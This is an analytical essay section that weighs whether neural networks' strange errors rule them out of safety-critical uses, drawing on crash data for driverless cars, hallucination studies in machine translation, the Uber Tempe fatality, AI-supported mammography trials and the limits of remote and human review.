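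People can attack human drivers too, but they rarely do, mostly because few people want to hurt strangers and those who do risk prison. The same restraints protect passengers in driverless cars. So the possibility of an attack doesn't make a driverless car more dangerous than a human driver, but it does make the past record less informative. The record shows only how the cars have fared against attacks people have tried, and the number of people willing to try can change for political or personal reasons unrelated to the cars.

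### When there are too many rare hazards to fix

Koopman gives the best reason to believe that strange errors are hard to guard against even when engineers work diligently. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk for a NASA workshop, supposes that a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and that its developer tests it for a billion miles. It will then meet about 1,000 surprises. What the developer gains by fixing them depends on how many different kinds there are:

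- If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each will come up once every 100 million miles. Testing will reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck the developer can fix them all.
- If there are 100,000 kinds, each will come up once every 100 billion miles. Testing will reveal about 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent. After the developer has fixed every one, 99,000 kinds remain, and the average distance between surprises has risen from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

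Many rare hazards are new combinations of ordinary things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross, and then go. But if the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it to "slow". A network may have been trained on many examples of people, poles and stop signs without learning that difference.

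The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes a similar argument about the car's own parts. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a problem, the essay gives 100⁶, or a trillion, as the number of places where something could go wrong. That figure counts each set of six subsystems many times. There are about 1.2 billion different sets, which is still far too many to check one by one.

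Koopman's arithmetic is convincing, but it does not show that the average is misleading. The car with 100,000 kinds of hazard has a surprise every million miles before the fixes and almost exactly as often afterwards. If human drivers do worse, the car is safer and will stay safer. As long as the car keeps driving in the same conditions, having so many hazards even makes the past rate a better guide to the future, because no single hazard contributes much to the total. So the low average could settle the matter even if Premise 3 is completely true.

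The arithmetic is a much bigger problem for a company whose car is not yet safe enough and that promises to fix it. It also matters if the hazards differ greatly in severity, because a billion miles of driving might reveal many hazards that dent a bumper without revealing the one that kills many people.

In a related argument in IEEE Spectrum, Cummings says that driverless cars move human error from the wheel to the code, rather than removing it from the road as their supporters often say they will. People made the error months or years earlier, and it stays latent, meaning that nobody can see it until the car meets the situation that brings it out. In March 2023, for example, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said that a faulty model had estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the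 right position.

Cummings concludes that latent errors are "far harder to mitigate" than a driver's. That seems right until somebody finds them. A passenger can notice a driver nodding off, but could not have noticed that Cruise's software handled buses incorrectly. Once engineers have found a latent error, however, they can try to remove it from every car. The fact that errors have moved from drivers to code also doesn't show whether there are more or fewer of them, so it cannot outweigh a crash count.

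### Whether a fix in every car makes the cars safer

Templeton thinks the ability to fix every car at once changes the comparison with people. Someone who crashes after misjudging a left turn may never do it again, but other people will keep making the same mistake, and each new driver has to learn from the beginning. When a driverless car makes a mistake, its developers look for the cause and update the software in all the cars. In *The paradox on robocar accidents*, Templeton claims that the particular mistake will then generally never happen again, while admitting that this is not completely true.

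A fix that quickly reaches every car may still cover only a narrow version of the mistake. Waymo installed its June fix for closed lanes in every affected car in 13 days, according to its report to NHTSA. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo made another change on 6 November, after the closed-lane incidents resumed in the autumn, and that three more cars entered closed lanes within days.

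Mark Dionne, a commenter on Templeton's article, objected in 2018 that fixing a neural network means retraining it, which may introduce new faults, as Boiten also argues. Templeton answered that only naive teams would build a whole car out of neural networks, and that the others used them mainly for perception, where developers can measure and improve accuracy. That answer no longer describes the industry well, because several companies now use end-to-end networks and even Waymo relies on learned behaviour for much of its planning.

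Koopman also warns that retraining may not fix a fault, and cites the school bus violations as an example. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning is partly to blame, because it is hard to work out which training data would change an unwanted behavior.

Whether a lower average settles the matter depends largely on whether fixes generalise, meaning that a fix for one mistake also prevents similar mistakes that nobody has seen yet. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that it may be impossible to prove a self-driving car safe before release. They would allow it on the road if its expected safety is acceptable and the developer can be relied on to reduce the remaining uncertainty by learning from experience. If fixes don't generalise, the developer can't reduce the uncertainty that way.

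Several kinds of evidence would help to show that fixes carry over to new places. After fixing the closed-lane fault, a developer could have outsiders arrange cones in ways its engineers had never seen, and count how often the cars still went through. It could also publish how many closed lanes its cars had handled correctly. Waymo's June recall report gives the number of failures but not successes, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it or tell how much a later fix reduced that rate. If fixes do carry over, each new city should also begin with fewer problems than the last.

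Koopman's example suggests counting repeats as another test. With 100 kinds of hazard, almost all of the 1,000 surprises would be of a kind that came up more than once. With 100,000 kinds, only about five would repeat an earlier one. A developer that keeps a careful log can therefore estimate how many kinds of hazard it hasn't met without knowing what they are. If most of this year's surprises are of new kinds, fixing last year's did little to prevent them.

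The crash record is ambiguous about whether the fixes generalise. The reduction in Waymo's injury crashes has stayed at about 80 per cent since its first few million miles, a plateau that Koopman's arithmetic would predict. But Waymo also moved into new cities over that time, and Teoh and colleagues attribute most of its reportable crashes mainly to other road users, so better software may not be able to prevent them. A yearly rate of only the crashes caused mainly by Waymo's cars would help separate these explanations. If that rate fell as the cars moved into new cities, it would be good evidence that the fixes generalise.

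## Whether a person can catch the error in time

According to premise 4, in translation somebody can correct a network's error before it does harm, but in driving nobody can. Such correction requires human review, in which a person checks a system's output before it takes effect. The reviewer needs enough time, something about the output has to look wrong, and the reviewer has to be able to judge the source, meaning whatever the system worked from, such as a foreign text, an X-ray or the road ahead. If any of these conditions fails, the error will probably get through. A fourth condition, that somebody can undo the outcome, makes up for some failures of the others.

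| Task | Enough time | An error that shows | A reviewer who can judge the source | An outcome somebody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated novel | Months | Usually, to someone who compares the two texts | Yes, if the publisher pays a translator | Yes, in the next printing |
| Translated hospital instruction | Minutes or hours | Only if the wording is odd | Often not, because doctor and patient each know one language | Not once the patient has taken the wrong dose |
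| Screening mammogram | Days | A false alarm does, a missed cancer may not | Yes, a radiologist | Further tests can clear up a false alarm, but a missed cancer may grow |
| Car at 60 km/h | Seconds at most | Often only when the car does something wrong | Yes, if somebody is watching the road | No |

If a person takes two seconds to notice a mistake and press the brake, a car at 60 km/h will travel about 33 metres in that time and need roughly 20 metres more to stop on a dry road. The premise that a person can catch errors in translation but not in driving is clearly right about a car with nobody watching. It is less right about translation, since a doctor can't usefully review instructions in a language they can't read. Some driving decisions also leave time for a person to check, because a car that has stopped to ask for help can wait for an answer.

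### Translations with no basis in the original

Google Translate once hallucinated sentences when given repeated Thai characters. Language models' hallucinations are subtler. According to *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), the models add perfectly fluent passages that are only partly detached from the original, so these are harder to detect than output that repeats itself.

Machine translation rarely produces severe hallucinations in widely used languages. For *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) had a small translation model, ALMA-7B-R, translate about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. An automatic detector flagged 0.01 per cent of the German translations and 0.46 per cent of the Chinese ones. Native speakers checked a sample of the flagged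 sentences and found severe errors in 87 per cent of the German and 97 per cent of the Chinese. At those rates, a novel of 10,000 sentences would contain about one hallucinated sentence in German and 46 in Chinese. A publisher can pay a translator to correct either version against the original, a job called post-editing.

Tang and colleagues then paired the model's hallucinations with better translations of the same sentences and trained the model to prefer the better ones. This cut the hallucination rate by 96 per cent on average, and by 89 per cent in three languages that the training had not covered. They also found that quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals could make a hallucination much more likely. In translation, at least, these errors were partly predictable and fairly easy to reduce, which counts against premise 3. Nobody has yet published similar evidence that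 a fix for errors at closed freeway lanes carries over to cases outside the training.

Languages with little training text are in a much worse position. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several GPT, Gemini and Claude models on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. All the systems did well in the major languages. But of the languages that aid organisations had marked as priorities, only Khmer and Lingala had a system that the researchers considered usable for translating from English. In Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, some language models scored so low that the researchers took the scores as a sign of hallucination.

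A system can also get worse without its users knowing. Google Translate's score for Somali into English fell from 58 to 37 between 2023 and 2025, then recovered to 59 in 2026. A nurse who had found it dependable in 2023 would have had no reason to stop using it. The scores are calculated automatically by comparing each translation with a reference version. The test included some of the companies' smaller models, so the best systems of late 2026 may do better.

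### When an absurd error is the safer kind

A reader's comment under Language Log's post on AI hallucinations reports that Google Translate translated the Hungarian for a quantity of beef shin as "beetle bark". A cook would notice that error before buying the ingredient. "Pork shin" would have been a much more human error, and the cook would have been much more likely to miss it and use the wrong meat.

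In an example from GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation*, a translation system mistook an Abkhaz biography of Dmitry Gulia for Tatar. The English version begins with a life sentence in July 1874, where the original gives a birth in February of that year. A reader who stopped there could think Gulia was a criminal. The following lines mention Doomsday, the KGB and a long series of sons-in-law, which should make anyone suspicious of the whole text.

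Milder oddities are easier to overlook. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. The visitors read her messages in Spanish and in English translation, and chose the picture that matched each one. Some translations were clumsy, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Others had the wrong meaning. A message about stepping on letters and signs became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

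Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed both the clumsy wording and the wrong meanings. Those who knew some Spanish noticed only the clumsy wording. Those who knew none missed both, although other English speakers had noticed the clumsy wording when the researchers tested the material. Xiao and colleagues think that people without Spanish relied on the translations more because they didn't know how to check them than because they trusted them. There were only 63 such visitors, and little was at stake in their choices.

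In translation, the errors least like a human translator's are often the ones a reader is most likely to reject, which weakens the argument that strange errors make neural networks unsuitable for the task. The dangerous errors are translations that read as competent writing but don't match the source text.

In October 2017, nobody seems to have caught a translation error before Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker over a Facebook post. The post was a photo taken beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning", which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". According to press reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the police released the worker after several hours of questioning. The translation was short, fluent and, next to a bulldozer, believable, but anyone who knew Arabic could have corrected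 it in seconds.

### Instructions that the doctor cannot read

The two tasks are most alike in medical translation, because a patient who misreads a dose can die. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, professional translators scored instructions for patients leaving hospital without knowing whether a person or an AI had translated them. In Spanish, 7 per cent of sections had errors that could affect the patient's care, both for the AI and for the professionals. The AI did far worse than the professionals in the other languages, with such errors in 41 per cent of sections in Vietnamese (against 14 per cent for the professionals), 52 per cent in Chinese (against 20) and 92 per cent in Somali (against 13).

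Other tests have had better results. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 sets of instructions to be accurate. *Beyond translation* cites a 2025 evaluation in which over 90 per cent of sentences in Spanish and Chinese were free of errors that could matter, though up to 6 per cent of instruction sets in Russian contained potentially harmful errors. Counting by sentence explains some of the disagreement over Chinese, because even if 95 per cent of sentences are sound, a section of ten sentences has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty sentence.

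*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether doctors would stop a bad translation. Sixty-five doctors who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, each with Google's Chinese translation, and decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese. Bilingual doctors had already judged that nine of the 28 translations posed at least a moderate risk to the patient.

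The doctors first decided without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty of them saw a quality rating from a program, and 35 saw a back-translation, in which Google had turned the Chinese back into English. The back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors. For a sentence giving the doses of two antibiotics, 94 per cent of the doctors who saw it correctly held the translation back, compared with 53 per cent of those who saw the rating. For a sentence telling patients that surgeons had drained their knee, the figures were 91 and 37 per cent. The ratings did worse partly because the program had rated two of the nine risky translations as consistent with the original.

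The doctors were best at catching the one translation that their bilingual colleagues had called life-threatening, which was about epilepsy drugs. A person translated Google's Chinese into English as "Your diagnosis is seizure of seizure", so the odd wording may have helped. But back-translation did not improve the doctors' decisions overall when the researchers weighted them by confidence. The doctors who used it caught more bad translations than the other group but were worse at accepting good ones. Rejecting a good translation is less of a problem in a hospital that can call an interpreter.

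Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested aids for spotting bad translations. They asked 73 Americans with little or no Spanish whether translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to pass on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. The participants recognised good translations more readily than bad ones. A table of questions about the text helped most, with each question answered once from the English original and once from the Spanish translated back into English. If one answer is to isolate for ten days and the other is two, a reader can see the problem without knowing Spanish. Highlighting the suspect words made no significant difference.

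Software can partly make up for a reviewer's inability to judge the source. The reviewer still needs about a minute to read and compare, and there is usually time for that in a hospital but not in a moving car.

### Radiologists with an AI assistant

Breast cancer screening is safety-critical, and it leaves time for someone to review the same image as the software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports the final results of a Swedish trial. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

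Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is 12 per cent fewer with AI, but the difference could be due to chance, because the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The upper end was still within the 20 per cent increase that the researchers had set as the limit for calling AI-supported screening no worse.

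*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews all three published analyses of the trial and adds that the AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44 per cent. Sánchez also notes that the trial covered one country and one AI system and did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

The result is surprising because radiologists often follow wrong advice. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated only 20 per cent of the mammograms correctly, down from 80 per cent. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. An AI's omissions also misled readers. Ten British screening readers found a median of 71 per cent of certain cancers unaided, but only 39 per cent when they used an AI that had failed to mark those cancers.

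In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists using AI missed 39 cancers that they had detected without it and detected 16 that they had missed without it, though they also cleared far more of the healthy women. Half of the 758 examinations in that study showed cancer, and the advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the experiment with false suggestions, both far higher rates than a clinic would see.

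In the Swedish trial, the software helped radiologists find more extra cancers than it may have caused them to miss, so using it was worthwhile even if their review did not catch every strange error. This result is some evidence against the strong conclusion that nobody should use neural networks for safety-critical tasks.

Doctors don't always catch a model's errors, though. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. As Sánchez points out, doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't tell how the model does across a hospital. They also have no alert to review when the model misses a case.

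### A safety driver who was not watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator was sitting at the wheel to take over if anything went wrong.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched its label for her several times between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Just over a second before impact, the software determined that a collision was coming, but Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms.

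The error was strange, since no attentive driver would lose track of a person because she might be a bicycle. The operator could not see the error from the driver's seat, because the car kept going, but could see the road. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Schneier (2019), in *NTSB Investigation of Fatal Driverless Car Accident*, summarises the agency's documents, which say that the operator was probably watching a streamed video. Schneier also blames lax management at Uber and limited public oversight. NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber for failing to guard against it.

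Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla using driver assistance steered out of its lane on a freeway in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier, killing the driver. NTSB found that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on a phone and did nothing to avoid the crash. In a television interview that a reader quotes in a comment on Schneier's post, Cummings says the brain is "wired to stop paying attention" once automation does well enough, which could explain both cases without assuming that the people involved were irresponsible.

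Even a willing driver needs time to take over. In a simulator study that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when the car prompted them to in non-emergency conditions. At 60 km/h, a car covers more than 400 metres in 26 seconds. Most people would be quicker in an emergency, but a driver-assistance system that has misread the road may give no warning.

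A low error rate therefore makes supervision harder. A driver whose car makes a mistake every ten minutes will stay alert out of fear, but one whose car makes a mistake once a year has hundreds of uneventful drives in which to conclude that watching is pointless. So premise 4 is closer to the truth for driver assistance than one might expect with a driver present, partly because of premise 1.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

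A driverless car has no one at the wheel who might get bored, but it can get help from people elsewhere. Marcus pointed out in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* (2023) that every "self-driving" vehicle on public roads had either a safety driver on board or someone watching remotely who could help. The industry defines remote assistance as a person elsewhere giving the car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself.

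Remote staff are useful mainly when the car has stopped or can safely stop. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour when it braked and hit a child, according to the NTSB. Afterwards, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb. The assistant could not have prevented the collision, because a car at that speed covers about 15 metres in two seconds.

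Eleven days earlier, a remote assistant had been in a much better position to help but gave the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that approached a school bus on the morning of 12 January. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an assistant in Novi answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

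Judged by the four conditions, this review should have worked. The car was standing still, the question had a plain answer, and any American driver knows what a school bus with flashing lights looks like. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant said no. The assistant may have had a poor camera view or answered too hastily.

The incident also differs from the earlier school bus violations in Austin, which Waymo had traced to its software. This time the software stopped the car and sensibly queried a remote assistant, who made the mistake, so retraining the network would not fix the problem. Waymo could instead ask a second assistant before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, or keep the car stopped while its sensors still detect flashing lights. Either change would sometimes delay the car. School Bus Fleet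 reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistants.

The number of staff also limits how quickly people can respond. During the San Francisco power cut, too many cars requested help at once. A company can hire more staff or reduce how often its cars need to request help.

Errors are harder to catch when a car doesn't request help. Remote assistance depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty, and networks can be highly confident and wrong. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had stopped first, so there was time for a person to look at the camera images and instruct it to stay where it was, but it moved off without waiting for advice. Cruise could have required a person's approval before a car moved after any collision. No such rule is possible for a confident error at 60 km/h, because only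 other software could check the decision fast enough.

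## The reply that human drivers also fail severely

The strongest reply to the argument is that people share the failings it lists. They make severe mistakes that nobody expects of them, and a century of trying has not prevented those mistakes. Premise 4 is also true of people, because a passenger can't reliably stop a human driver's sudden mistake at 60 km/h. If these failings made a driver unsuitable, no person could hold a licence. Somebody or something has to drive, so the useful question is whether people or machines do less harm. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* makes this case at length and treats human driving as "the control group" for judging the machines.

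### How many people die on the roads

The World Health Organization estimated that 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021. In the United States, 39,254 people died in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The number has been falling since 2022. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 36,640, or 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, which counts deaths more broadly, estimates 18,460 for those six months, 2 per cent fewer than a year earlier.

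| Factor in the crash, United States, 2024 | Deaths | Share of all road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A driver over the alcohol limit | 11,904 | 30% |
| Speeding | 11,288 | 29% |
| A distracted driver | 3,208 | 8.2% |
| A drowsy driver, as recorded | 644 | 1.6% |

The shares overlap, because a drunk driver may also be speeding. The figure for drowsiness is almost certainly far too low, since police have no roadside test for tiredness. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024) estimated that 17.6 per cent of fatal crashes in those five years involved a drowsy driver. The estimate comes from a statistical model, built from detailed crash investigations, that predicts which drivers had been drowsy. The true share is so uncertain that NHTSA has given a range of 2 to 20 per cent of deaths.

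Drunk driving and speeding don't account for all fatal crashes, and the roads would still not be safe without reckless drivers. NHTSA's counts imply that about 68 per cent of the car and light-truck drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 were neither drunk nor speeding. Many of them did nothing wrong, because the count includes drivers whom somebody else hit.

### Strange errors that people make

Some drivers press the accelerator when they mean to brake. Gardner Business Media's *NHTSA Safety Advisory Targets "Pedal Error"* cites an NHTSA-commissioned study that put the number of resulting crashes in the United States at about 16,000 a year, mostly at very low speeds. Another study for NHTSA, which drew partly on news reports, found only 15 a month. Slow crashes in car parks seldom make the news, so the lower figure probably misses most of them.

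Some drivers go the wrong way down a motorway. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Fatal wrong-way crashes on divided highways, United States, 2014-2023* summarises a study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), which found that 4,164 fatal crashes of this kind killed 5,730 people in ten years. The yearly number of crashes rose from 278 to 520. Many wrong-way drivers are drunk, which explains the error afterwards but doesn't help oncoming drivers foresee it.

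Drivers sometimes look straight at a motorcycle and don't see it, which is the human error that most resembles a neural network's. In a 2018 experiment, Kristen Pammer and colleagues showed 56 adults photographs of traffic and asked whether each scene was safe. They added an unexpected motorcycle or taxi to the last photograph. Of the people shown the motorcycle, 65 per cent failed to notice it, compared with 31 per cent of those shown the taxi. One explanation is that drivers learn to look for the vehicles they usually meet, and motorcycles are uncommon. A network trained on few photographs of motorcycles might miss them for much the same reason.

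Drivers also black out. In Glasgow in December 2014, a bin lorry killed six people after its driver lost consciousness. He had blacked out at the wheel of a bus four years earlier and had not told the licensing authority. Some people use vehicles as weapons. In Nice in 2016, a man drove a lorry into a crowd and killed 86 people, and in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, another man killed 14 by driving into a crowd. Letting people drive means accepting that a few of them will do this, even though it isn't an error in the ordinary sense.

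These cases show that people also fail absurdly, but not that people and machines are equally prone to any particular failure. The reply has to hold for particular failures too. For example, Skeptic asks how Waymo's rate of violations involving stopped school buses compares with that of human drivers. Koopman writes in a footnote to *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the available data suggest Waymo's cars are "perhaps 10x worse" than people at this. He doesn't show the calculation there, so the figure is unconfirmed. But if it is right, the comparison with people counts against this part of the cars' behaviour, even though it favours the cars overall.

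### What the 94 per cent figure means

Supporters of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes, and some conclude that automation could prevent nearly all of them. The figure comes from a survey of 5,470 American crashes between 2005 and 2007, which NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) summarises. Investigators went to the scene and normally chose one "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash. The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain. Investigators assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of cases.

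NHTSA warns that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Solution* (2020) complains that officials and organisations still quote the figure as if it showed both cause and fault. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction where an overgrown hedge hides the oncoming traffic, and hits a car. The last failure was the driver's, but trimming the hedge would also have prevented the crash, and the hedge would block a driverless car's view too.

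The survey's categories also cover more than the phrase "human error" suggests. Of the crashes assigned to drivers, 41 per cent involved a failure to notice something and 33 per cent a bad decision, such as misjudging a gap or wrongly predicting what somebody else would do. Poor control of the car accounted for 11 per cent, and sleep and similar lapses for 7 per cent. Although driverless cars don't fall asleep, they also have to predict what other people will do.

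IIHS researchers used the same survey to estimate how many crashes automation would prevent if every car in the country drove itself, had perfect sensors and took the same risks as people do (*Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, 2020). Such cars would avoid crashes due only to failures of perception (23 per cent) and crashes with an incapacitated driver (10 per cent), about a third in all. An industry group objected that driverless cars would also obey the law. If they also avoided crashes due to speeding and traffic violations, the share avoided would rise to 72 per cent on the same data, according to Fudzilla's *Self driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes*. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate in between, that obvious human errors such as drunkenness and law-breaking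 account for about half of crashes.

Waymo's cars have since done better than the lowest of these estimates, at least in the cities where they operate, with roughly 70 to 80 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers by the main measures. This is consistent with the IIHS researchers' statement that self-driving cars could prevent more than a third of crashes if their makers put safety ahead of passengers' convenience.

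All of these estimates leave out the crashes that automation adds. If human drivers had 100 crashes, and driverless cars avoided 80 of those but had 15 new ones, the reduction would be 65 per cent. Crashes caused by strange errors would be among the 15. No one can predict the number of new crashes by studying human crashes, so the 94 per cent figure would be a poor reply to the argument even if it meant what people take it to mean.

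### How reliable people are

Some sceptics think the reply badly underrates human drivers. Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal failure in 10 billion decisions. When this estimate circulated in 2022, an excellent result for a neural network was 99.997 per cent accuracy, or about one failure in 33,000 attempts. By that comparison, people were about 300,000 times more reliable.

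The figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess, but a bigger problem is that hardly any of those decisions could cause a death by itself. A driver who drifts out of the lane usually notices and steers back, and if not, somebody else may sound a horn or get out of the way. Shetty and colleagues use an estimate of 1,490 conflicts for every collision when drivers turn left across oncoming traffic, where a conflict is an event that would end in a crash if nobody braked or swerved. So people make dangerous mistakes far more often than they crash, and the estimate based on 100 decisions per mile counts every corrected mistake as a success.

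Road and car design also reduces the harm from drivers' mistakes. Rumble strips wake people who nod off, barriers separate them from oncoming traffic, and airbags save some of those who crash anyway. The American death rate fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.19 in 2024. Some of the gain came from changes in behaviour, such as less drunk driving, but much of it must have come from better cars, roads and medical care. The sceptics' arithmetic would count the whole gain as drivers becoming almost three times as reliable, but human attention and judgement are unlikely to have improved that much.

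Driverless cars benefit from the same roads, so the fair comparison is between a person in a car and the whole driverless car. At 100 decisions per mile, Waymo's cars have made about 27 billion decisions over 271 million miles, with two or three fatal crashes, or one per 9 to 14 billion decisions. The same calculation for human drivers in Waymo's cities, away from freeways, gives one per 4.5 billion or so. This doesn't prove that the cars are better, but a 300,000-fold gap would be obvious, and there is no sign of one.

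The sceptics are still right that the standard is very high. Passing a test of 10,000 photographs is almost no evidence that a network can meet it. The human record also includes driving in snow, on mountain roads and in places that no company has mapped, where driverless cars have little or no record.

### Which human driver to compare with

The right comparison for judging whether driverless cars will reduce deaths is with the drivers they would replace, who aren't quite the same as the average driver. A robotaxi may replace a sober taxi driver, or it may carry home somebody who would otherwise have driven drunk.

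The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, so a careful person deciding whether to ride in a driverless car has reason to want it to be safer than that average. In 2024 there were 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, of which 0.36 were in crashes involving a drunk driver. Without those crashes, the rate would have been 0.83, or 30 per cent lower. That is roughly the rate for sober drivers if drunk drivers cover only a small share of all miles. Waymo's cars have about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than the average, so they would probably also have far fewer than sober drivers, unless alcohol plays a much bigger part in injuries than in deaths.

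A driver who never looks away from the road is a more demanding comparison. Waymo has built a model of such a driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). In 2022 its researchers tested the model in simulations of real fatal crashes in Arizona. In the role of the vehicle that had to respond to somebody else's mistake, the model avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. The number of crashes was small, and Waymo built both the model and the software.

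Waymo also used that model to defend its car's part in the Santa Monica collision. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five vehicles waiting in line at a stop sign near a school. A nine-year-old got out of the last vehicle and ran across the street between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit the child, who fell and then walked to the kerb. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

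Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the child at once and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so by these figures the Waymo hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy ((6/14)² ≈ 0.18).

Koopman objects that the model tests only what a driver does once the child is visible. A careful, competent driver would have slowed down earlier because of warnings such as the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars. Quick reactions are a poor substitute for that caution. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman notes that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

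Waymo's own figures suggest that its car would have avoided the child if it had been driving a little more cautiously, at 15 mph instead of 17. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. The square of the Waymo's speed in mph fell from 17² to 6² or less, a drop of at least 253. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started at about 16 mph, the square root of 253. A car that started at 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching the child, if the child had appeared at the same distance and the car had reacted in the same way. This result is rough because the speeds are rounded. A person reacts more slowly, and so would have had to be driving even more slowly to stop in time.

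The speed limit was 25 mph where the collision happened, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the Waymo was therefore probably speeding in that zone moments before the crash. That is possible, since a car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. But the Waymo had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating, and the NTSB has not reported its speed inside the zone.

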